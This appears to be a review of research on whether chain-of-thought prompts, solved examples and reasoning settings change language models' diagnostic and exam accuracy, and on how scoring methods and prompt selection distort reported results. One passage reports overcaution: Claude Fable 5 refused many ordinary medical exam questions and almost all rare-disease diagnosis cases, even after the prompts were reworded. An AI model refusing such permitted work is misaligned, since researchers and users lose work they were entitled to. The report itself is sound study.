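Asking a model to write out its reasoning helps little if it already does so. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, using 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. These are not diagnostic tasks, but the design is unusually careful, with each of eight models answering every question 25 times under each prompt.

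The direct prompt told models to "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking." Compared with this prompt, "Think step by step" raised the average accuracy of all five ordinary models, by 13.5 points in Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a non-significant 4.4 in GPT-4o mini. In a third condition, the researchers gave no instruction about how to answer, and most models still wrote some reasoning. Part of the apparent benefit of chain-of-thought prompting therefore reflects the accuracy models lose when the direct prompt forbids reasoning, and the size of that benefit depends on how well the direct prompt prevents it.

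The three reasoning models' scores changed much less. The request raised o3-mini's score by 2.9 points and o4-mini's by 3.1, and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. It also made the models take 20% to 80% longer, or an extra 10 to 20 seconds per question.

Meincke and colleagues also measured the share of questions that a model got right in all 25 trials. CoT often lowered this share, even in models whose average accuracy rose. It fell by 17.2 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved clearly, by 10.1 points. For example, a model might answer an easy question correctly in all 25 trials and a hard one in 5. If CoT changes these counts to 23 and 15, average accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, but the model no longer gets either question right every time. A majority vote over the 25 trials would get both right, since each question now has more right answers than wrong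 ones.

Unprompted reasoning explains why a gain shrinks towards zero but not why there is a loss, because (1 − *r*)(*q* − *d*) is zero when *r* is 1. The request also reduced, by 13.1 points, the share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash always got right. Something about the request must have made its answers worse or less stable, but the experiment doesn't show what.

### Models too weak to reason reliably

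Wu and colleagues' test only partly supports the idea that CoT is harmful because a model is weak. The weakest models lost the most in relative terms, but not in points. Savage and colleagues' results fit this idea better, since the templates for analytic and differential reasoning hurt GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4.

Solved examples, by contrast, seem to help weaker models more than stronger ones. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step through mathematics problems, with and without solved examples in the prompt. They corrected for answers in an unexpected format, so any remaining gain had to come from better reasoning. The examples clearly helped Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They didn't help Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 1.5B, and larger recent models usually did as well or better without them.

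Size can't be the whole explanation, because a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 became more accurate with examples and a newer one with 1.5 billion didn't. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models have learned these patterns of reasoning in training, so including the examples in the prompt no longer helps. When the researchers replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B hardly changed, so the model apparently made little use of the examples.

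A weak model may thus become more accurate when shown how to reason but less accurate when told to reason without guidance. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of prompt for diagnosis on the same weak model with readable answers in every condition.

### Examples that clash with a model's own style

Solved examples can substantially lower the accuracy of a model that reasons well without them. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, compared three models on school mathematics problems rather than diagnostic tasks. Mathstral is a 7-billion-parameter model trained specially for mathematical reasoning. Qwen2.5 7B is a general model that is also good at mathematics, and Llama 3.1 8B is a general model without a particular emphasis on mathematics.

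Besides the usual human-written solutions, the researchers built prompts from solutions that each model had written itself. Here are the accuracies, with eight solutions wherever the prompt has any and with a second prompt to extract the answer from few-shot replies:

| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
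| Human-written solutions | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| The model's own solutions | 83.3% | 89.4% | 75.8% |
| Its own, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |

Human-written example solutions lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 11 points and raised Llama's by more than 12. Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between guidance and distraction. Examples guide a model towards writing out its steps, but they also make it imitate someone else's style and format. Llama needed the guidance. In one output shown in the paper, it starts with a wrong answer, works out the right one, and then reasons its way back to the wrong one. Mathstral worked step by step without being prompted to, so the examples were mostly a distraction.

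Replacing human solutions with the model's own tests this account. The examples still demonstrate reasoning, but without the foreign style, and nearly all of Mathstral's loss disappears. Style may not be the only difference, however. Human solutions can also be shorter or skip steps, and a model that copies them may reason less carefully. This may also be why three solved examples reduced the benefit of CoT in Caminha and colleagues' hardware test.

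The evidence that human-written solutions lower Qwen's accuracy is weaker than the paper suggests. The text gives Qwen's best score with them as 83.4%, but the results include 87.6% with four examples and a second prompt to extract the answer, only one point below the 88.6% Qwen scored when given only the problem. Mathstral never scored above 74.2% with human-written solutions.

The nearest parallel in diagnosis is Qwen 2.5-VL. When Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues added 20 solved brain images, it was the only one of nine models whose broad diagnoses got worse. Possible causes include a clash of style and difficulty handling so many images. Testing the same examples with text descriptions in place of the images would help to distinguish between these causes.

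### Unreadable answers and refusals

Pushkin and colleagues also scored the answers with a simple program that looked for the marker used in the human-written solutions. With one such solution in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0%, but it scored 86.9% when a second prompt asked it to state its final number. Mathstral scored 60.8% and 72.2% respectively. The models differed mainly in how readily they adopted the marker, though anyone who saw only the program's scores would conclude that a single example had nearly destroyed Qwen's ability to do arithmetic and had harmed Mathstral much less.

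A model may also score lower because it declines to answer. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same direct prompts. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, Claude Fable 5 scored 79.7%, while the other three scored 94.3% to 96.0%. Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions and got 96.6% of the rest right. The refused questions weren't especially hard. Of its 258 misses, including refusals, 215 were on questions that all three other models got right.

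On RareBench, where the task is to name a rare disease from a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, while the other models refused none. The prompt had described the model as a "clinical decision support system". Okonkwo and colleagues retried the refused cases with plainer wording, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. In every RareBench refusal under the original prompt, the system blocked the reply before the model wrote anything and returned it empty, so prompting techniques that work by improving the model's reasoning cannot help with these refusals.

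### Models with little room to improve

A model that already scores close to 100% can gain only a few points. In *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, adding "Please reconsider" raised accuracy on urinalysis images by 2 to 12 points, depending on the model. Gemini started at 92%, so it could gain at most 8 points.

How close a model is to its ceiling depends on the test. Claude Opus 5 made the right diagnosis in 90.7% of the simulated consultations in *KlinikeBench* (2026). The best of seven systems in *ClinEdge* (2026) passed only 8 of 32 real cases, which clinicians had chosen because they expected pattern matching to fail on them.

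If recent models don't respond to prompts mainly because their accuracy is already near the ceiling, prompts should matter again on hard cases. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of this in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*. They gave three models 286 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*, with either the radiologist's written findings or the images. The basic prompt asked for the most probable diagnosis. The CoT prompt added "Please think step by step", and a third prompt told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results. They called this third prompt self-consistency, although it produces only one reply.

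The study was about bias, so each case appeared in eight versions that differed only in the patient's stated race and sex, with three runs of each. Averaging the published accuracies over the eight versions gives:

| | Basic | Step by step | Ten repeats in one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, written findings | 81.6% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, written findings | 55.0% | 55.2% | 54.5% |
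| Gemini 2.5 Flash, written findings | 55.4% | 54.9% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5, images | 49.7% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, images | 25.1% | 25.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, images | 26.4% | 26.2% | 26.4% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed average accuracy by about half a percentage point at most. Horiuchi and colleagues found no significant difference between prompts (p = 0.78 with written findings, 0.95 with images). Their test pooled the three models, so opposite effects could have cancelled out, but the table shows no sign of that. Accuracy was only 25%, so a ceiling effect can't explain the lack of a significant difference.

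Unprompted reasoning could explain why the same prompt helps one model and harms another. All three models can reason without being asked, and the basic prompt didn't forbid it. The study doesn't report the reasoning settings, so it is unclear how much each model reasoned before answering the basic prompt.

### Knowledge and findings that the model lacks

The same table suggests another reason. Replacing the images with a radiologist's description of them raised accuracy by 32 points in GPT-5, 30 in Claude and 29 in Gemini. The models evidently made many of their errors on the images because they didn't see or recognise the abnormality, and reasoning can't make up for a finding they have missed. *ClinEdge* also reports that all seven systems failed 11 of the 32 cases, often because they had all missed the same finding in the same image.

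Sometimes the case lacks the information needed for a diagnosis. In 28 of the 124 chest cases, imaging was not enough and a tissue sample would have been needed. With its best prompt, GPT-4 got only 7 of these 28 right, compared with 67 of the other 96.

It is harder to show that a model lacks the medical knowledge. Researchers could check by separately asking the model for the typical features of each disease it missed. If it can't describe the disease, a longer chain of thought won't help. Training on medical text may not help either. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, the medical models Med42-8B and MedGemma-27B were among the least accurate, though they are much smaller than the leading general models.

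Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, compared adding information to a prompt with adding instructions. Seven recent models had to name the fault in 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant from a summary of 52 measurements. Without help, they averaged 64.7%. Adding one line with the diagnosis of a specialised statistical program, which was right 83.3% of the time, raised this to 77.4%. When Kim also instructed the models to weigh the two sources and not defer automatically to either, accuracy was 76.1%, a change that could easily be chance.

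The instruction did change the kind of errors models made. They copied fewer of the program's mistakes (6 instead of 15, out of 99 chances) but also ignored more of its correct answers (161 instead of 140, out of 295). *Ask Before You Diagnose* reports a similar shift in psychiatry, where prompting made models less likely to diagnose too early but more likely to withhold a diagnosis when they had enough information.

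The models also differed in how they responded to the added line. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the program's answer in 97% of runs where it was wrong and the program was right, but kept its own answer in only 25% of runs where it was right and the program was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 never switched in either situation. A line from a good program would therefore help Sonnet 5 and one from a bad program would harm it, while neither would affect Opus 5.5. The 25% figure is rough because the program was wrong on only 25 runs, but the difference between the two models is large. Differences in how far the prompt overrides a model's own reading of the case may be a common reason why few-shot examples, criteria and other added material have mixed effects.

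### Reasoning effort is not a chain-of-thought prompt

The reasoning-effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it replies. Users send it alongside the prompt, as a level such as "low" or "high" or as a maximum number of tokens. A CoT prompt is an instruction in the text to write out steps in the reply.

The effort setting and the prompt can be varied separately. With the effort set to "high", a direct prompt for the RECIST case can still produce a two-letter reply that is easy to score. With the effort set to "none", a CoT prompt makes the model do all its reasoning in the reply. In Wu and colleagues' results for Qwen3, thinking raised the scores, while a CoT prompt mostly lowered them.

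Other studies also find that changing the reasoning setting improves accuracy where prompts had done little. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* compared the model's Instant and Thinking modes on questions from a British exam for physicians. On questions about diagnosis, Instant gave 123 correct answers out of 135 (91.1%) and Thinking gave 130 (96.3%). Thinking therefore made fewer than half as many errors, although Instant's accuracy was already high. The 135 answers include repeated trials of the same questions, so they are weaker evidence than answers to 135 different questions would be. On questions about causes of disease, Thinking made one error and Instant made none.

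*Ask Before You Diagnose* found that larger thinking budgets also improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's psychiatric diagnoses but did not reliably stop it from diagnosing too early.

Kim found that raising the effort from low to high increased the average accuracy of four models by 5.2 points (95% interval 2.2 to 8.2) on the chemical plant task. It did not reliably improve any of five models on vibration recordings from damaged bearings, but that test had only 72 cases from 28 recordings and could have missed a moderate gain. The plant data may also give a model more to work out, because they include 52 measurements to compare.

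When the prompt also included the program's diagnosis, high reasoning effort added only 2.2 points in the chemical plant, and the interval included zero. More reasoning helped the models read the measurements but had no clear effect on how well they chose between two conflicting answers.

### How far the evidence reaches for recent models

In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One prompt was a direct request for possible diagnoses with probabilities. Another made the model argue against its leading diagnosis before revising it, and a third made it summarise the problem, test each diagnosis and then defend or change it.

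The paper leaves accuracy for each prompt to a companion study, but it counts the pairs of models that were both right (738) or both wrong (374) on the same case. If the pairs were formed within each prompt, there were 1,500 in all, which implies that overall accuracy was about 62% and that the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong 74% of the time. If each model had been right on a random 62% of cases, the second figure would have been 53%. Many of the difficult cases were thus difficult for all five models, which limits how much of the results any one model's reaction to a prompt could explain.

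The third prompt led the models to produce reasoning with 33% more structure of the kind that compares one diagnosis with another. The paper's figures can't establish whether it also made the diagnoses more accurate. Patel found that the reasoning graphs of two models were about as similar when both were right as when both were wrong, so a change in the form of the reasoning is poor evidence of a change in accuracy.

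There is even less evidence for models released since mid-2026. Okonkwo and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 with direct prompts only, and *KlinikeBench* ranks 31 models without comparing prompts. Kim's experiments include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but they vary the reasoning effort and the advice in the prompt and don't compare prompts with and without CoT. None of these studies shows whether a CoT prompt helps or harms the newest models on a diagnostic task.

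A useful experiment would test one such model on the same cases at low and high reasoning effort, using both a direct prompt and a CoT prompt at each setting. If CoT helped only at low effort, the most likely explanation for its failure elsewhere would be that models already reason without being prompted. If CoT lowered accuracy at both settings, researchers would need to examine the replies more closely.

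## How scoring and answer format create apparent prompting effects

A correct diagnosis counts toward a model's score only if the reply finishes within the length limit, a program finds the answer in it, and that answer matches the reference. A prompt that changes the form of the reply can therefore change how often correct diagnoses are not counted.

In the RECIST case, a model might work out that the sum has grown by 24% but reach its output limit before writing "PD". Or it might begin by explaining why this isn't a PR, and a program that takes the first label in the response would record PR. Strict matching may also reject a synonym, and a model that favours a particular letter will score better or worse depending on which letter marks the correct option.

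A formula shows how such errors affect the score:

measured accuracy = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*f*

Measured accuracy depends on how often the model is right, how often the scorer accepts right answers, and how often it accepts wrong ones by mistake. Suppose a model is right on 60% of cases with either a direct or a chain-of-thought prompt. If the scorer accepts 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones with the direct prompt, measured accuracy is 59.8%. If it accepts 92% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones with the chain-of-thought prompt, because the longer replies are harder to read, measured accuracy is 56.0%. Chain-of-thought then appears to lower accuracy by almost 4 points, although the diagnoses are just as good.

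The errors can be far larger. With one solved example, Qwen2.5 scored either 3.0% or 86.9%, depending on the method used to extract its answers. Invalid answers may also explain some of the losses among the 95 models Wu and colleagues tested.

### MedGemma on 4,183 exam questions

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* reports one of the best-known results against CoT in medicine. It tested MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, on MedMCQA, a collection of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The questions cover 21 subjects, so many test anatomy or pharmacology rather than diagnosis.

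The researchers set the temperature to 0 and capped replies at 256 tokens, or roughly 1,000 characters. A program took the first valid letter in each reply, and replies without one counted as wrong. These are the results for the model with 4 billion parameters:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Share of answers that were A |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| Question and options, no instruction | 43.0% | 41.2% |
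| CoT | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Three examples | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| Three examples with CoT | 40.8% | 68.4% |

Chain-of-thought prompting corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 correct answers wrong, a net loss of 238. A split this uneven is practically impossible by chance. The paper's full paired comparison implies accuracies of 54.1% without chain-of-thought and 48.4% with it, rather than 47.6% and 41.9%. The accuracy levels are therefore uncertain, but the difference is 5.7 points in both cases.

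The researchers attribute the loss to the written reasoning. They suggest that MedGemma absorbed clinical reasoning in training and that writing out steps overrides it with something less reliable. In one case of organophosphate poisoning, the model named the right antidote, atropine, and then chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. In a sample of 200 answers that went from right to wrong, about 91% of the chains were longer than 500 characters. But 500 characters is only half the cap, and the paper doesn't report that share for chains that corrected an answer.

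They also argue that the parser can't be responsible, because it failed on only 1.4% of direct replies and 2.1% of CoT replies. Those figures cover only replies in which the parser found no letter. If a reply was cut off while discussing the options, the parser would record the first letter mentioned and not count a failure.

The candidiasis case described earlier may be an example. The CoT prompt told the model to analyse each option, and the reply began with "A) Tuberculosis". The reply was still discussing option B when it reached the 256-token limit. The recorded answer was A, but the model may never have chosen tuberculosis. The paper includes two other spoiled answers with their options. The recorded answer is A in both, although the reasoning in one leans towards A.

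The share of A answers gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy fell because replies ran out of space, assuming that all such replies were counted as A. Since A is correct for 32.2% of the questions, these replies would be right 32.2% of the time instead of, say, the direct prompt's 47.6%. If the finished replies chose A as often as the direct answers did, about 12% of replies must have run out of space to bring the share of A up to 52.3%, which would lower accuracy by 1.8 points. If the finished replies chose A only as often as it was correct, about 30% must have run out of space, which would lower accuracy by 4.6 points.

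On these assumptions, the cap and the parser would account for between a third and four fifths of the loss. The paper doesn't report how many replies reached the cap. If few did, the cap and the parser would account for almost none of the loss. MedGemma's weights are public, so anyone could check by repeating the test with a cap of 2,000 tokens.

Lack of space can't explain the drop with three examples, because the replies were only one letter long. The model answered A so often that its accuracy of 35.7% was barely above the 32.2% it would have scored by always answering A. The labels in the examples may have encouraged this. The researchers describe further prompts with balanced labels and reordered examples, which could test that idea, and a self-consistency experiment, but they report no results for any of these.

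### Reading the probabilities of the letters

The researchers also scored MedGemma without having it generate text, by taking the option letter with the highest next-token probability as its answer. They call this method cloze scoring. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 51.8% on all the questions, and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 64.5% on 1,000 of them. The researchers conclude that the models contain more knowledge than their written answers show.

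The smaller model's gain of 4.2 points is odd. At temperature 0 a model writes its most probable token, so if that token is an option letter, both methods must return the same answer to the same prompt. The gain must therefore come from replies that began with something else or from a difference in the prompts. Unreadable replies can explain at most 1.4 points of it. For the larger model, the paper gives no direct-prompt score on MedMCQA. It compares the 64.5% with 38.2% on PubMedQA, a different test in which the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe.

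Google's own scores for these models are higher still. They come from the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) and, for the 70.2%, from the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026):

| Model and test | *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, MedMCQA | 47.6% direct, 51.8% cloze | 55.7% |
| 27B, MedMCQA | 64.5% cloze | 70.2%, or 74.2% with extra computation |
| 4B, PubMedQA | 45.8% | 73.4% |
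| 27B, PubMedQA | 38.2% | 76.8% with extra computation |

The smaller model's direct score on MedMCQA is 8.1 points below Google's, a larger gap than the loss from CoT. The researchers tested the models Google had released, so Google's use of MedMCQA's training questions to train them can't explain the gap. It must come mainly from the prompts, the software or the scoring. Google tuned its prompts by hand, and notes in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* that changing them sometimes had a significant effect.

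On PubMedQA, the researchers' scores for the two models are 28 and 39 points below Google's. Google used 500 questions and the researchers used 1,000, but sampling can't explain differences that large. The larger model also did worse than the smaller one in the researchers' test and better in Google's, which suggests that the researchers' set-up was failing to capture the larger model's answers. Because the set-up underestimates the model so badly, its results are weak evidence about whether CoT harms the model's accuracy.

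The paper's discussion also seems to reverse one PubMedQA result. By the paper's definitions, the smaller model scored 13.8% when given the first half of each abstract and 44.5% when given the second half, but the discussion concludes that the opening matters most and advises cutting text from the end. Abstracts usually put their findings last, so cutting from the beginning makes more sense. The 13.8% score is also well below the 33% expected from guessing. Perhaps the model answered "maybe" when it wasn't given the findings, which is reasonable but counts as wrong whenever the reference answer is yes or no.

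### The order of the options

Reordering MedGemma's answer options changed its answer on 59.1% of questions on average, and accuracy fell as low as 20.2%. Another experiment in the same paper contradicts this drop in accuracy. The model answered 1,000 questions under four different orderings, and its accuracy averaged 45.1%, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. A vote over the four reached 49.0%. Accuracy could not have averaged 45.1% if reordering cut it to between 20% and 27%.

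A simple scoring mistake could explain the low figures. If the program moved the options but left the answer key on the old letter, a model that followed the right diagnosis to its new place would lose the point. The last column below shows the accuracy to expect from this mistake if the model always sticks to the same option and its errors fall evenly on the wrong ones:

| Change | Reported accuracy | Expected if the key didn't move |
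|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Wrong options swapped | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Random order | 27.3% | 25% |
| All moved by one place | 20.2% | 17% |
| All moved by two places | 21.9% | 17% |

If the options move by one place but the answer key does not, every right answer is scored as wrong, and a third of the remaining 52.4% match the old letter by chance, which gives 17%. This is close to the reported score, but the unmoved key is only an inference, and one example in the paper has a correctly moved key. The 59.1% would also be too high if the program compared letters instead of the options they stood for. The researchers have published their code, so others can check.

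There is better evidence that some models favour options in a particular position. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) tested models on questions about medical images, with the correct option either always first or always last. InternVL3-1B was 10.5 points more accurate when the correct option came first, while an early 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA was 7.3 points more accurate when it came last. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy differed by only 0.4 points.

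Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on up to 1,000 labelled questions to predict the correct option from the model's internal state just before it replies. Taking answers from the classifier reduced the three position effects to 2.1, 3.6 and 0.1 points and raised average accuracy on three tests, for example from 57% to 79% with Gemma 4B. They take this as evidence that the models contain information that their written answers do not express.

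That may be partly true, but the classifier also learned from the labelled questions. When the researchers replaced every image with a blank one and retrained the classifier for Qwen3-VL-8B, it still got 68.4% on a set of radiology questions. The model got 69.6% answering in writing with the real images. Patterns in the questions evidently account for much of the classifier's score. In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained two models on the same kind of questions. The classifier stayed ahead by 11 points on the radiology questions and by 5 on another set, but written answers matched it on pathology images.

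### Is sensitivity to wording real?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, none of them medical, with 12 prompt templates each. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Those scores came from the probabilities of the options. When another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the full replies and judged whether they meant the same as the reference answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores. Twelve scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3 points, so this is probably a slip for 1.7.)

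The unstable method is close to the cloze scoring that *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* recommends. Cloze scoring avoids length limits and parsing errors, but it can be unreliable when a model is about to write "The correct answer is". All the option letters are then unlikely as the next token, and the most likely of them may be a poor indication of the answer the model would have given.

Fixed rules sometimes work as well as a judge. When Hua and colleagues scored answers to mathematics problems with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, the scores were about as stable as the judge's. Such a program is harder to write for diagnoses, because two names for a disease can overlap in meaning without being equivalent.

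The human check also shows a limit to the claim. Annotators graded replies to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. They gave the same verdict under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% of the graduate-level science questions. For the rest, the wording, or something else that varied between prompts, changed whether the answer was right. Average accuracy can stay almost constant even when individual answers change between right and wrong.

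Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, found the same pattern in diagnosis. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 949 diagnostic questions from MedQA without the answer options and had a model judge the free-text answers by meaning. Then they changed one feature of the prompt at a time:

| Change | Cases whose correctness changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.9% |
| Patient is very worried | 13.6% | 58.7% |
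| Case told in the first person | 15.2% | 59.6% |
| User states a misleading belief | 31.6% | 49.2% |
| Answer options shown | 28.3% | 82.1% |

Rewriting the case in the first person lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but it changed about 7% of answers from wrong to right and about 8% from right to wrong. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would miss that the wording changed whether the answer was correct for about one patient in seven.

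However, the temperature was 0.7, so some answers would have changed even with identical wording. If the model had an even chance of being right on 28% of the cases and was consistently right or wrong on each of the others, rerunning one prompt would change the correctness of 14% of the answers, which is about the size of the effects of tone. Li and colleagues ran each prompt five times but don't report how often the answers to the original prompt differed between runs. Randomness is much less likely to explain the effect of the misleading belief, which lowered accuracy by almost 11 points.

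Answer format had the largest effect. Showing the answer options makes the task easier, and it raised accuracy by 22.2 points on MedQA but by only 3.9 points on MedXpertQA, a harder exam.

They also tested five models on 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. A language model rewrote each question as a neutral case description, without emotional language, irrelevant details or the patient's own guesses. The models then listed fewer diagnoses. A larger share of these were plausible, but the lists missed more of the likely and dangerous ones. An extraction error can't easily explain such a consistent change in content, although removing a patient's guess may sometimes remove a useful clue.

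A weaker study, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), includes an example that distinguishes a change of format from a change of diagnosis. The model had to give its diagnosis in a structured format with a field called "answer". After a change of vocabulary, it still diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease but called the field "My answer is", so a program looking for the exact field name would have missed the diagnosis. After a change of sentence structure, it answered pulmonary oedema, which was wrong. The overall results are less informative because the study used 100 questions per condition, and the "accuracy" that falls from 98–99% to about 94% is the share of valid responses, not of correct diagnoses.

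### Errors by the judging model

A judge that scores answers by meaning can recover an answer from almost any format, but it also makes mistakes. Two clinicians reviewed pairs of diagnoses for Li and colleagues. They usually agreed when the judges had marked a pair as a match, but they often called a pair a close or vague match when the judges had marked it as a non-match. The free-text scores may therefore be somewhat too low.

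The reference answers can also be wrong. For the patients' questions, three language models proposed the reference diagnoses, and a diagnosis counted if at least two models agreed on it. In a sample of 50 questions, both clinicians found that the list of dangerous diagnoses was incomplete for 10. A model that named one of the missing diagnoses would have received no credit.

The choice of judge can affect how stable a model's scores appear across prompts. In Hua and colleagues' test on science questions, the standard deviation of Gemini's scores across prompts was 0.5 points with a GPT judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers. For the other six models, the two judges gave almost the same results.

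If a judge has the same error rates with both prompts, the formula at the start of this section gives a measured difference of (*c* − *f*) times the true one. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would therefore reduce a true gain of 10 points to 8.5. It can create a gain where none exists only if its error rates differ between the prompts, for example because it accepts long, confident replies more readily. To rule this out, clinicians would need to grade a sample of replies from each prompt, including some that the judge marked wrong, without knowing which prompt produced them.

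## How prompt choice can inflate a reported score

A reported score can be inflated in two ways, even if the scoring program makes no mistakes. First, if researchers try many prompts and report only the best one, that prompt will probably do worse on new cases. Second, the score may be sound but its lead over a rival may come from unequal treatment, for example if one model gets 32 attempts at each question and the other gets one.

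### The best of ten equal prompts

Suppose a team writes ten prompts for a diagnostic task, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests them all on 100 cases. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, so luck alone will put some prompts at 66% and others at 75%. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring prompt should therefore score about 77%, which is 7 points above its true accuracy.

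But the ten scores aren't independent, because all the prompts were tested on the same cases. An easy set of cases raises all the scores together, so picking the highest score benefits only from the luck that the prompts don't share. If the scores correlate at 0.6, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − 0.6), which reduces it to about 4.5 points. That correlation is realistic, because it means that two prompts differ in correctness on about 17 of 100 cases, as in the earlier paired comparison of a direct prompt with a CoT prompt.

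The excess depends on the number of prompts and the number of cases. These are the expected values in points, still with equally good prompts and a correlation of 0.6:

| Prompts tried | 100 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 2.9 |

Reporting the score of the highest-scoring prompt inflates the result most when many prompts are nearly equal. If one prompt is much better than the rest, it scores highest almost every time, and its score needs little correction.

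Using the same labelled cases to choose a prompt and to report its score inflates the score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it applies even though prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* by having Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions in that set, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. For ten prompts that are each 70% accurate, the simple formula predicts a similar excess of 11 to 18 points with 16 questions and 3 to 4 points with 256, depending on the correlation.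 Hu and Tang also found inflated gains in the validation scores of GEPA and MIPROv2, two programs that automatically search for good prompts.

### Ten configurations on six datasets

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) also compared ten configurations in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o-mini 200 cases from each of six datasets, none of them diagnostic. One configuration was a direct prompt. Three were few-shot prompts with 100, 200 or 300 fixed examples, and three used only the five most similar examples from pools of those sizes. In the last three, the model revised its own instructions after seeing its errors on some of the examples.

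The table compares the best configuration's lead over the average of all ten with the lead that luck alone should produce, assuming a correlation of 0.6:

| Dataset | Average of ten | Best | Lead | Lead expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary Math QA | 58.9% | 66.0% | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Logical Fallacy Detection | 79.9% | 85.5% | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Navigate (following directions) | 67.7% | 71.5% | 3.9 | 3.2 |
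| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 88.7% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Social IQA (social common sense) | 77.6% | 79.0% | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Fact Checker | 83.3% | 86.5% | 3.3 | 2.6 |

On BoolQ and Social IQA, the top-scoring prompts lead by less than chance would typically produce, so there is no reason to think they are better than the others. On the mathematics and logic questions, the leads are about twice as large as expected from chance, and some of the differences are probably real.

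Krazius and colleagues tested the best configuration against the second best on five of the six datasets, leaving out Fact Checker because three configurations tied for first place there. Ties for second place brought the number of comparisons to eight. None was significant, and every p-value was 1.000 after correction for multiple testing. However, four of the eight compared two configurations of the same method, such as 300 fixed examples and 200, and the runner-up is by definition the configuration whose score is closest to the winner's. These tests therefore can't show that the choice of prompting method makes no difference.

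The study didn't test the larger gaps for statistical significance. On the mathematics questions, the direct prompt scored 54.5% and the best configuration 66.0%, a difference of 23 questions out of 200. Even if their errors were unrelated, the McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction for choosing the best-scoring configuration. With the usual overlap in errors, the p-value would be much smaller.

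### Choosing on some cases and testing on others

A team can avoid the winner's curse by picking its prompt on a development set of labelled cases and then scoring only that prompt on a separate test set. In the example with ten equal prompts, the winner would still score about 74.5% on the development set. Its luck doesn't carry over to new cases, so its expected score on the test set is its true accuracy of 70%.

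This works only if the team doesn't rewrite the prompt after a disappointing test score and try again on the same cases. Doing so turns the test set into a second development set.

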